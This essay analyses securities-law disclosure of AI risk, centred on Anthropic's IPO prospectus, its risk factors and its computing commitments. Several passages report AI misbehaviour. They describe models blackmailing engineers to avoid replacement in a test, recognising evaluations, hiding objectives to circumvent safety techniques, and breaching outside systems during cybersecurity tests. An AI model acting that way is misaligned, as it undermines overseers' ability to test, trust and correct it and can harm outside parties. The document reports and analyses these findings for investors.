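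An AI incident can harm the public far more than it harms the developer's shareholders. Suppose an incident would do $3 trillion of damage to outsiders and has a 1% chance of happening in a year. The expected harm to outsiders that year is $30 billion. If courts and regulators made the developer pay $200 billion, and it lost nothing else, its shareholders' expected loss would be $2 billion, or 0.13% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. Even if claims took everything the company had, the shareholders' expected loss would be $15 billion, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth.

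Insurance might not cover the rest. CBS News quotes Anthropic as conceding that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry.

Catastrophes large enough to destroy every asset cause a different problem, because an investor choosing between securities cares how each would perform relative to the others. The figures below are invented.

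| Incident | Loss on the developer's shares | Loss on other shares | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harms only the developer's business | 33% | 0% | 33 points |
| Ruins the developer and damages the economy | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| Destroys all assets | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The worse an incident would be, the more reason investors have to avoid the developer's shares, unless the incident would damage other investments just as much. If two shares have expected values of $100 and $50, a 10% chance that everything becomes worthless reduces them to $90 and $45, so the first is still worth twice the second. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, made the same point about Anthropic's shares and debt, writing that if its AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

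This holds even when the probability is large. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Under a literal reading of *Basic*, few facts could be more material, because the loss would be total. But the figure doesn't help an investor choose between two shares. The State of AI concludes that such a warning is either the most material risk factor ever filed or "a category error", and that competent lawyers could argue for either.

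The category-error view goes too far, though. Someone who learns that the world may end soon has a reason to save less and spend more, which is an investment decision even if it doesn't favour one share over another. Shareholders also vote, and *TSC* was about voting. Concern for their own survival gives shareholders a good reason to elect directors who would slow the work down, although it is unclear whether a court would accept this as the reasoning of a reasonable shareholder.

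In practice, a developer with strong evidence that its model could kill everyone would probably have to treat that evidence as material for more ordinary reasons. The evidence would suggest that the model could do serious damage short of extinction. It would also be likely to alarm customers and lead to government restrictions, either of which could lower the share price long before any catastrophe.

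### The diversified investor

One response to the problem of harm to outsiders is that many investors own shares in companies across the economy. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that funds tracking stock indexes would buy up to 30% of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of the year. If an AI incident damages hospitals, banks and power companies, an index fund loses money on its shares in those companies, even if the developer bears none of the loss. Supporters of this view, who often call such funds "universal owners", have developed it mainly in relation to climate change.

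Suppose a fund owns 1% of the $1.5 trillion developer and 1% of all other listed shares, which are worth $60 trillion. An incident costs the developer $500 billion and the other companies 5% of their value, or $3 trillion. The fund loses $5 billion on the developer and $30 billion on its other shares, so an analysis of the developer alone would leave out six-sevenths of the fund's loss.

This can reverse what an investor wants the developer to do. Suppose that delaying a model would cost the developer $10 billion and reduce the chance of the incident over the coming year from 1% to 0.5%. For someone who owns only the developer, the delay saves an expected $2.5 billion, which is less than it costs. Across the whole market, it saves an expected $17.5 billion, so the index fund should prefer it. Information about the risk would then matter to the fund even if the risk were too small to matter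 to the developer's value.

The wording of *Basic* makes it hard to read current law this way. The Court said to judge an event's magnitude in light of "the totality of the company activity" and, for mergers, referred to its significance to the company that issued the shares. Both phrases point to the developer's own business. A developer reporting effects on the whole market would also have to estimate damage to thousands of companies it knows little about, which could produce the avalanche of information that the Court wanted to avoid in *TSC*.

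An index fund can't do much by trading on the information, either, because it has to hold the developer's shares as long as they are in the index, and selling them would not protect its other holdings. The information is useful mainly for voting and pressing management. But at Anthropic, the people with the most votes are among the least diversified. Khaleej Times puts the seven co-founders' combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and thezvi explains that a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

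Diversified investors may not want caution anyway. The fund in the example also owns companies that would profit from better AI. If a year's delay cost those companies more than $7.5 billion in lost productivity, the fund would be better off without the delay. A stock portfolio is also a poor measure of harm to people. Deaths affect its value only through company profits, so an incident that killed many poor or retired people might hardly change it.

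## What must the risk-factor section say, and what have AI developers put in it?

A developer that decides a danger is material usually describes it in the risk-factor section of its prospectus and annual reports. The rule that governs this section is only a few sentences long, but in Anthropic's prospectus the section runs to 93 pages and includes a warning about the survival of humanity.

### What Item 105 requires

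Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The company must group the risks under headings, give each one a subheading that describes it, and explain concisely how it affects the company or its shares. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that any company could face, such as a recession. A company that includes them must put them at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

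A separate rule requires a prospectus's risk factors to be in plain English, which the SEC defines to include short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also put a bulleted summary of no more than two pages near the front. In 2020, the SEC changed Item 105 to require the "material" factors instead of the "most significant" ones, hoping this would make the sections shorter and more focused.

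Companies don't have to say how likely a risk is, how much it might cost or what they are doing about it. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Item 105 lets a company write only that this "could" happen, whether it believes the chance is 25% or 0.1%.

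Lawyers have good reason to make the section long, because adding a risk costs a company almost nothing and leaving one out can be very expensive in court. Courts also often dismiss claims over optimistic forecasts if the company accompanied the forecasts with specific warnings. Congress wrote a version of this protection into law in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on an older version, developed by judges, for its prospectus.

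### When "could" is misleading

*In re Alphabet* (2021) is the leading case on companies that describe a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. It comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In March 2018, Google's staff found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data to outside app developers since 2015. According to the shareholders who later sued, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators and invite comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included a warning that privacy and security failures could damage the business, but the reports did not mention the flaw Google had found. The Wall Street Journal revealed it in October, and Alphabet's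 shares fell.

A lower court dismissed the shareholders' case, and the Ninth Circuit revived the main claims. It held that a company can mislead a reasonable investor by warning that a risk might arise when it already has. The court was ruling on allegations, so it did not decide whether Alphabet had committed fraud. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The Facebook litigation extended the rule. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. Facebook argued that the risk was still in the future because its business had not yet suffered. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the misuse itself had already occurred.

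The Supreme Court heard argument in a challenge to the decision in November 2024, then dismissed the case without ruling. Other appeals courts have been more lenient. The Third Circuit has asked whether the harm in the warning had itself materialised, and the Sixth Circuit has treated risk factors as statements about the future that reveal little about the present. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are all based in the Ninth Circuit, where shareholders can usually sue them.

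Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital's network in March, and in May the developer tells investors only that its models "could gain unauthorised access to third-party systems". Shareholders could argue that this wording implied no such break-in had happened. They would still have to show that the break-in was material. A careful lawyer would write that the company's models *have* gained such access and may do so again.

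### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk factors take up 28% of its 335-page prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* puts them at more than 70,000 words, which would take an average person about five hours to read.

Anthropic's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is more guarded than the headlines about it. The company presented it as a concern raised by people inside the company and by researchers, regulators and others in the industry. As quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic also tied the danger to systems that lack enough safeguards, particularly if people misuse or weaponize them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

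Anthropic was more direct about how hard it is to know whether a model is safe. In a confidential draft seen by Wang and Soni, reporting for Reuters, Anthropic warned that models may recognise when it is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves well only when tested could pass every evaluation. Anthropic added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, and that it might discover these only after it releases the model and a serious incident occurs.

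The filing also covers AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic's models write much of its code and carry out some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine the work meant to catch it. CBS News reports a further warning that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Yet using AI to improve AI is also Anthropic's business plan, and by Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in thezvi, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise.

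Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company also described the market for insuring AI risks as young, and said it might not find cover for some liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic also conceded that it could not guarantee that its safeguards were adequate or that it would correctly identify which of a model's abilities to restrict.

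The draft presents safety work as a cost with an uncertain return. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called it "resource-intensive" and said it competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. The company did not disclose how much it spends on safety. In September, it had said elsewhere that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that frequent, overlapping releases are inherent to staying at the frontier. Investors can therefore learn from the risk factors that safety competes with growth, but not how much Anthropic gives up for safety.

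Some of the warnings concern the models' own interests. Anthropic said that its models might have or develop some form of sentience or moral status, and that if more people accepted this, it could bring regulation or public pressure. IBTimes UK reports that the filing raises consent, welfare and "digital slavery" as commercial risks.

Anthropic stated that several of its risks had already materialised, as the *Alphabet* rule encourages. The table separates these from risks that had not. It draws on Nolan, IT Masters Mag, Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

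| Subject | What Anthropic said had happened | What it said could happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to outside systems | Four models entered real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests | AI systems take harmful action at scale without human intervention |
| Evading oversight | Its models got better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Anthropic becomes less able to measure whether models have the goals it intended |
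| AI-driven research | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some safety research | Progress outruns its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models |
| Misuse | Attackers used AI in high-profile cyberattacks | Misuse in biology does even greater harm |
| Training delays | It postponed a new base model by more than a month to improve protection against theft | Delays reduce revenue and let competitors get ahead |
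| Government action | The president told agencies to stop using its models; the Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk; export restrictions made it disable two models for a time | The government takes similar action again |
| Computing capacity | It underestimated how much it needed | It overestimates and pays for idle capacity |
| Insurance | The market for AI risks is immature | Nobody can insure a catastrophe |
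| Human survival | People inside and outside the company raised the concern | AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction |

Sources disagree on whether blackmail belongs in the middle column. Mills reports Anthropic as saying that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK says that the warning concerns advanced future systems and that Anthropic does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. Mills's version fits better with Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, which describes a fictional test where the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

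Both accounts could be accurate but describe different passages, since Anthropic repeats many of its points. If Anthropic had written only that future models "could" behave this way, a shareholder might have invoked the *Alphabet* rule. But the claim would have been weak, because Anthropic had itself published the test results more than a year earlier.

Hindustan Times is also mostly wrong to describe the four models' break-ins as previously undisclosed. At the end of July, Anthropic announced breaches of three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and in September Reuters reported a fourth incident. The prospectus seems mainly to have added details, such as how long the sessions lasted.

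### From the September draft to the November amendment

Anthropic's confidential draft, which Reuters saw in September, had roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261, compared with 48 pages describing the business. The risk-factor section was about 13 pages longer in the public filing of 26 October. The draft already contained the most striking warnings, including those about models resisting shutdown, hiding information, using blackmail and recognising tests, as well as the government's actions against the company.

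The contents of the extra pages are harder to identify. Hindustan Times, relaying Reuters, reports that the October version contained more risk disclosure than the draft. It describes the training delay and the four models' break-ins as news from the public filing, though some of this may have been in the draft without attracting attention. Anthropic also had legal developments to cover, including a September appeals court decision upholding the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

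The amendment of 2 November made mainly financial changes. Anthropic added its third-quarter results and filled in a table of contractual obligations that had been blank in every earlier version, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Rijo reports that it also added text on AI safety. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, which gives investors a figure for the "large and growing share" of code mentioned in the risk factors.

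### What the SEC's staff asked

In comment letters on a draft registration statement, SEC staff may ask a company to explain an accounting policy, support a boast with evidence or say more about a risk. The company replies in writing. Congress introduced confidential review in 2012 for smaller "emerging growth companies". Mondaq's *SEC Issues Updated Guidance For Nonpublic Review Of Draft Registration Statements* explains that the SEC opened confidential review to larger companies in 2017 and expanded it again in March 2025. Anthropic is not an emerging growth company, so it relied on the SEC's later policy.

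When a company files publicly, its confidential drafts become public too, so outsiders can compare them. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared Anthropic's seven versions and concluded that the SEC's staff had made the company say less. Anthropic deleted a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". It replaced projected revenue per employee with a figure based on past revenue. It also added caveats to its annualized revenue figure, including that the figure counts money from customers Anthropic later cuts off for breaking its usage policy.

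These are changes to sales claims and financial measures. The lawyer has seen the same SEC comments on other fast-growing companies, so he infers that the SEC prompted these changes. His inference is plausible but unproven. National Law Review, which also compares drafts, cautions that some edits reflect new events or management's own choices. Neither comparison provides evidence that SEC staff asked Anthropic to strengthen, soften or explain its warnings about catastrophe.

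The SEC's comment letters and the replies to them should settle this, but the SEC publishes them no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. Counting from 18 November, when Anthropic set its price, its letters could come out on about 17 December at the earliest. On the same timetable, the letters on SpaceX's prospectus could have come out in July.

While Anthropic's draft was still under review, CNBC asked SEC chair Paul Atkins about its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Asianet Newsable, he called it "an unusual type of disclosure" and said, "I haven't seen it yet." He probably meant that he had not seen another company disclose such a risk, though he could have meant that he had not read the draft. Atkins said that the SEC's staff do good research and ask good questions to bring out the necessary disclosure. He did not suggest that the warning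 was a reason to stop the sale.

### How other developers describe AI risk

Risk factors take up about 38 of the 277 pages (14%) in the main body of SpaceX's prospectus. Those pages had to cover rockets, satellites and a social network as well as xAI, so SpaceX had far less room than Anthropic did in its 93 pages to explain how an AI model might go wrong. The difference doesn't prove that SpaceX was less candid.

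Large technology companies have warned about AI in their annual reports for years. Microsoft added such a warning in 2018, and Alphabet followed a few months later. The warnings mostly concern flawed products. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Microsoft told investors that algorithms may be flawed, training data may be biased and AI may generate harmful content. It also acknowledged that poor practices, by Microsoft or others, could harm individuals, customers or society. Alphabet has focused on ethical, legal and technical problems that could damage its brands and demand for its products. Meta has warned that its AI spending may not pay off, that its models may produce misinformation or biased results, and that others may misuse the models it releases openly.

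A failed AI product would hurt Alphabet but could ruin Anthropic, so the two companies can reasonably give the same technical problem very different amounts of space, even if Anthropic's models are no more dangerous than Google's. Anthropic could also have been accused of telling a half-truth if its prospectus had been much calmer than its executives' speeches.

### Too mild, or just boilerplate?

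Mowshowitz complains in thezvi that the filing is too mild, and that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, which the SEC's plain-English rule tells companies to avoid in this section. He thinks Anthropic treats giving models the right goals as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal company. His complaint about the wording is fair, because "People have raised concerns that AI poses existential risks" commits Anthropic to much less than "we think AI could kill everyone, and our chief executive puts the chance at 10% or more".

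Mowshowitz also calls documents of this kind mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks the parts that matter deserve a close reading. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Much of Anthropic's section covers competition, hackers, dependence on key staff and other risks found in most technology prospectuses.

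But the boilerplate criticism doesn't fit the AI passages very well, because they include details specific to Anthropic, such as four break-ins during tests, a delayed base model and worsening measurements of a model's goals. David Hsu of the Wharton business school raised a different objection, telling CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that its abilities could outpace safety. He called this a problem of governance with consequences for society. Item 105 can get a company to admit such a conflict but doesn't require the company to resolve it.

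### Do risk factors inform investors?

Research suggests that risk-factor sections are more informative than complaints about boilerplate imply. Campbell and colleagues found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them. Companies that disclosed more risk also had more volatile shares afterwards, which suggests that investors used the information, though some of the volatility may have come from the risks themselves rather than from their disclosure.

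Specific detail seems to matter more than length. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies named particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts. When risk factors were more specific, the market reacted more strongly to the annual report and analysts were better able to assess the company's risk. By this standard, Anthropic's account of its four models is more useful to an investor than its sentence about humanity.

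Investors can also miss important changes. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports. Companies that changed their wording tended to do worse over the following months, and changes in the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared them with the earlier ones. A portfolio that bet against companies that changed their wording and bought those that did not would have beaten the market by up to 1.88% a month. The advantage may be smaller now that software can compare two documents in seconds.

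If the pattern holds for AI developers, Anthropic's first annual report could reveal more than its prospectus. Readers could compare the two to see which risks the company had first described as possible and later reported as having happened, and which warnings it had removed.

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many companies described the risks in general terms or gave little detail on how they were addressing them.

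The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of the large companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation, disclosed by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so they usually describe a chatbot that embarrasses them or a supplier that leaks their data. Percentages like these also count every disclosure equally, whether it is a retailer's single sentence about its chatbot or Anthropic's account of models that broke into other people's computers.

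## What must be disclosed about capital spending and computing contracts?

Item 105 lets a developer warn that it may overpay for computing without giving any figures. Other rules require the figures. Some are the SEC's own, and others are US accounting standards, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes and the SEC recognises. Under these rules, Anthropic disclosed purchase and lease commitments totalling $900.9 billion, about 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

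### Item 303: cash and known trends

Item 303 of Regulation S-K governs the part of a filing where management explains the company's results and finances. The company must analyse whether it can get enough cash for the next 12 months and, separately, for the period after that. It must also describe its material cash requirements, including commitments for capital spending, and state when the payments are due, their general purpose and where it expects to get the money.

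The duty to discuss known trends and uncertainties covers liquidity (the company's ability to pay its bills) as well as revenue and income. It applies to material effects that are "reasonably likely", which the SEC has described as a lower standard than "more likely than not" but higher than "remote". So an executive can't leave out a threat just because its odds are slightly below even. Investors have already sued over AI spending.

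Anthropic's explanation of its third-quarter loss is a good example of what the rule produces. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in three months. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to computing bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). Without this explanation, investors would see in the accounts that a profit had become a loss and would have to guess why.

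Item 303 also used to require a table of contractual obligations. The SEC dropped that requirement in 2020, so Anthropic had some freedom over the table, which it left blank until 2 November. It had less freedom over the third-quarter accounts it added the same day, because accounts in a registration statement expire. National Law Review calculates that Anthropic's June accounts would have expired on 13 November, five days before it set its offering price.

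### The same computers, owned, leased or bought as a service

Under US accounting standards, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of identified equipment or buildings for a period of time. The customer puts the lease on its balance sheet, as an asset and a matching liability, on the day the owner makes the equipment or buildings available. Until then, the customer records no liability for a lease it has signed and only has to describe the lease, if it is significant, in the notes to its accounts.

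A cloud contract usually isn't a lease, because the provider decides which machines do the work. The customer records the cost as it uses the service. If the customer must pay a minimum regardless of use, it has a purchase commitment, which also stays off the balance sheet. The accounting standard on these commitments requires companies to disclose the fixed payments for each of the next five years. The standard covers only contracts with more than a year to run that the customer effectively can't cancel and that helped the supplier finance its facilities. Item 303 has no such limits, so large companies generally disclose more than the accounting standard requires.

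Suppose three developers each want the same $10 billion of chips, which last five years. The first buys them with cash, the second leases them for $2.5 billion a year, and the third pays a cloud provider $2.5 billion a year. At an interest rate of 8%, five payments of $2.5 billion are worth about $10 billion today.

| | Owned | Leased | Cloud service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment disclosed before delivery | $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
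| Cash paid in the first year | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Purchases of equipment in the cash-flow statement | $10 billion | None | None |
| Asset on the balance sheet at delivery | $10 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Liability on the balance sheet at delivery | None | $10 billion | None |
| First-year cost before operating profit | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| First-year interest, charged after operating profit | None | $0.8 billion | None |

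Capital spending alone would suggest that the first developer was investing heavily and the other two were investing nothing. Anthropic resembles the other two. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

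### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed total commitments of $895.4 billion in its amendment of 2 November. Only $320 billion appeared in the table of obligations, nearly all of it purchase commitments. The other $575 billion or so was in leases that had not begun and contracts signed after 30 September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion was due within 12 months and that payments continued until 2045.

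Eight days later, another amendment raised all of these figures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

Some of the money may never be due. In the 2 November figures, $213.8 billion came from contracts that had usable termination rights or would begin only once certain conditions were met, so about three-quarters of the total was firm. But the total omits $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed dollar amount, mostly for Google's chips.

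The terms of the largest contracts come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the figure for Google comes from a later Hindustan Times report.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five years after each lease begins | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
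| SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after such a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

Adding the Amazon and SpaceXAI figures doesn't give a reliable forecast of spending, because the first is a minimum and the second a maximum. Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google their minimums however little it uses. Anthropic wrote in the September draft, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries Reuters' account of that draft, gives the SpaceXAI contract as up to $84.5 billion and the Microsoft minimum as $31.4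 billion. By the public filing of 26 October, these two figures had grown by almost $50 billion combined.

### Suppliers that are also investors and lenders

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the rule on dealings with insiders, covers a large shareholder only if it owns more than 5% of the company's voting shares. Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, but thezvi explains that they hold a class of shares without votes. They may therefore fall outside Item 404, although accounting standards separately require companies to disclose material dealings with anyone who can significantly influence their management.

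Anthropic disclosed the conflict in its draft anyway. CNA reports that the company described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors all at once, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

Broadcom leases its chips to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent. The loan would consist of notes that Broadcom could convert into shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the standard interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom could convert the notes at a 15% discount to the market price. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* adds that certain defaults could make much of the lease debt due immediately and limit Anthropic's ability to use the loan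 to pay it.

Some arrangements are disclosed only in pieces. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors that traces these contracts through suppliers' filings, describes a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the company's roughly $35 billion of debt, and the details are spread across four other companies' filings. The newsletter also found that CoreWeave, a listed cloud provider, issued a press release about a deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, but did not mention the deal in any SEC filing.

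### What SpaceX and the large technology companies report

A company must report separately on each segment whose results its top decision-maker regularly reviews when allocating money. For each segment, it must disclose revenue, a measure of profit and the main expenses that this person sees. Disclosure therefore depends on how the company is organised internally. If executives manage AI as part of a cloud division, the accounts can include AI in that division's figures without reporting it separately.

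Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all publish their total capital spending, but they don't have to disclose how much of it paid for training models. Amazon comes closest, because it breaks down additions to property and equipment by segment, though its cloud segment combines Amazon's own AI models with ordinary data storage and computers rented to Anthropic. The companies' headline totals also aren't quite comparable. Microsoft's usually includes finance leases (leases that resemble a purchase), Meta's includes the repayments on such leases, and Alphabet's mainly counts cash spent on equipment. In mid-2024 Microsoft had $108.4 billion of finance leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centres.

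SpaceX has to report revenue, profit and main expenses for its AI segment, which none of those four companies has to do for AI alone. But Anthropic's contract could make the segment's results much harder to interpret. At full delivery, expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. If SpaceX counts this as AI revenue, the segment could become profitable by renting computers to a competitor even if SpaceX's own Grok models lose money. SpaceX must disclose the revenue from any customer that provides 10% or more of its total revenue, though it doesn't have to name the customer.

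Profits also depend on how long a company expects its chips to last, because it spreads their cost over that period. For the $10 billion of chips in the example, the yearly cost is $3.33 billion over three years, $2 billion over five and $1.67 billion over six. Management makes this estimate, and if the estimate changes, the company must disclose any material effect on profit. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years, which it expected to cut that year's costs by about $2.9 billion. The same month, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was making equipment obsolete faster. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so it makes fewer of these estimates, but it will owe Broadcom five years' rent even if the chips are out of date after three.

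### What a delay would do to Anthropic's cash

Item 303 would require Anthropic to discuss a delay in releasing models if management thought the delay was reasonably likely to have a material effect on liquidity. The rule doesn't require the company to calculate the effect of a delay that nobody plans, though some state treasurers have asked for such a calculation. The estimate below is an independent calculation based on the published figures, and Anthropic has not endorsed it.

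Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. It raised $79.3 billion by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, and $26 billion through the private placement. The banks' over-allotment option added $12.2 billion, which goes to Anthropic because the company is the seller of those shares under its *S-1/A-1*. These amounts total $249.3 billion before fees.

The estimate makes these assumptions:

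- **The delay.** Anthropic releases no new models from 1 October 2026 but continues to sell its existing ones.
- **Computing.** It pays its commitments on schedule and buys nothing else. This costs $70.7 billion in the first year. The other $380.9 billion due by the end of 2030 is spread evenly over 39 months, which makes the second year cost $117.2 billion.
- **Other costs.** These stay at $18.6 billion a year. In the third quarter, costs other than share-based pay and the donation charge were about $14.5 billion, of which computing was roughly $9.8 billion.
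- **Revenue.** It stays at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year, falls to half of that at once, or stops completely.
- **Everything else.** Anthropic doesn't borrow or cancel any contracts. Taxes and interest are left out.

The table gives the cash left at the end of the delay.

| Length of delay | Revenue holds | Revenue halves | No revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | $239 billion | $222 billion | $205 billion |
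| 12 months | $228 billion | $194 billion | $160 billion |
| 24 months | $160 billion | $92 billion | $24 billion |

For example, if revenue halves for 12 months, Anthropic goes from $249.3 billion to $193.9 billion, after receiving $33.9 billion and paying out $70.7 billion and $18.6 billion.

On these assumptions, Anthropic could pay its bills through a two-year delay even with no revenue. Without the money from the share sales, it would run out of cash after about 21 months if revenue halved. The third year would be much harder than the first. With half its revenue, Anthropic would then be spending about $102 billion a year more than it received, and the remaining $92 billion would last about 11 months.

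The least realistic assumption is probably that payments are spread evenly. Bills are likely to grow as suppliers deliver capacity, so the second year could cost less than $117 billion and later years more. The estimate also leaves out the $150 billion to $175 billion of payments without fixed amounts, some of which could fall due during a long delay. However, Anthropic had about $14.8 billion of unused bank credit and could save up to $3.1 billion a month by cancelling the SpaceXAI contract. Investors and lenders would react well before the cash ran out, which could make it expensive or impossible to raise more.

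### Why fixed commitments discourage a pause

A company that can cancel its computing contracts saves money by pausing training. Anthropic would save very little, because most of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the computing. Once it has paid for the chips, using them to train another model adds little cost, while leaving them idle produces nothing.

The commitments also assume growth. If revenue stayed flat, the second year's computing bill alone would exceed revenue by nearly $50 billion. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculates that if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would total about $200 billion over the next four quarters. A year's delay that kept revenue flat would then give up roughly $130 billion. Digitec expects growth to slow, so the real loss would probably be smaller, but a board considering a pause would still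 have to weigh a large, fairly immediate loss against a safety benefit that is hard to measure.

Pausing alone would cost Anthropic more than pausing with its competitors. If only Anthropic stopped releasing models, many of its customers could switch to a better model elsewhere. They would have less reason to leave if every developer stopped, and Anthropic's revenue might hold. In the table, the difference between revenue holding and revenue halving is $34 billion over one year and $68 billion over two. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and thinks the rest of the industry would have to take part. The contracts give Anthropic a financial reason not to slow down alone, in addition to any strategic one.

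However, Anthropic could pause training without leaving its computers idle. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion. Anthropic also told investors that demand for its models exceeded its capacity. It could therefore move some machines from training to serving customers, or to safety research, and recover part of the cost. This would work better for a pause of a few months than for one of two years, because customers might no longer want the old models by then. Anthropic postponed a base model by more than a month while these contracts were in force, so they evidently don't prevent short delays.

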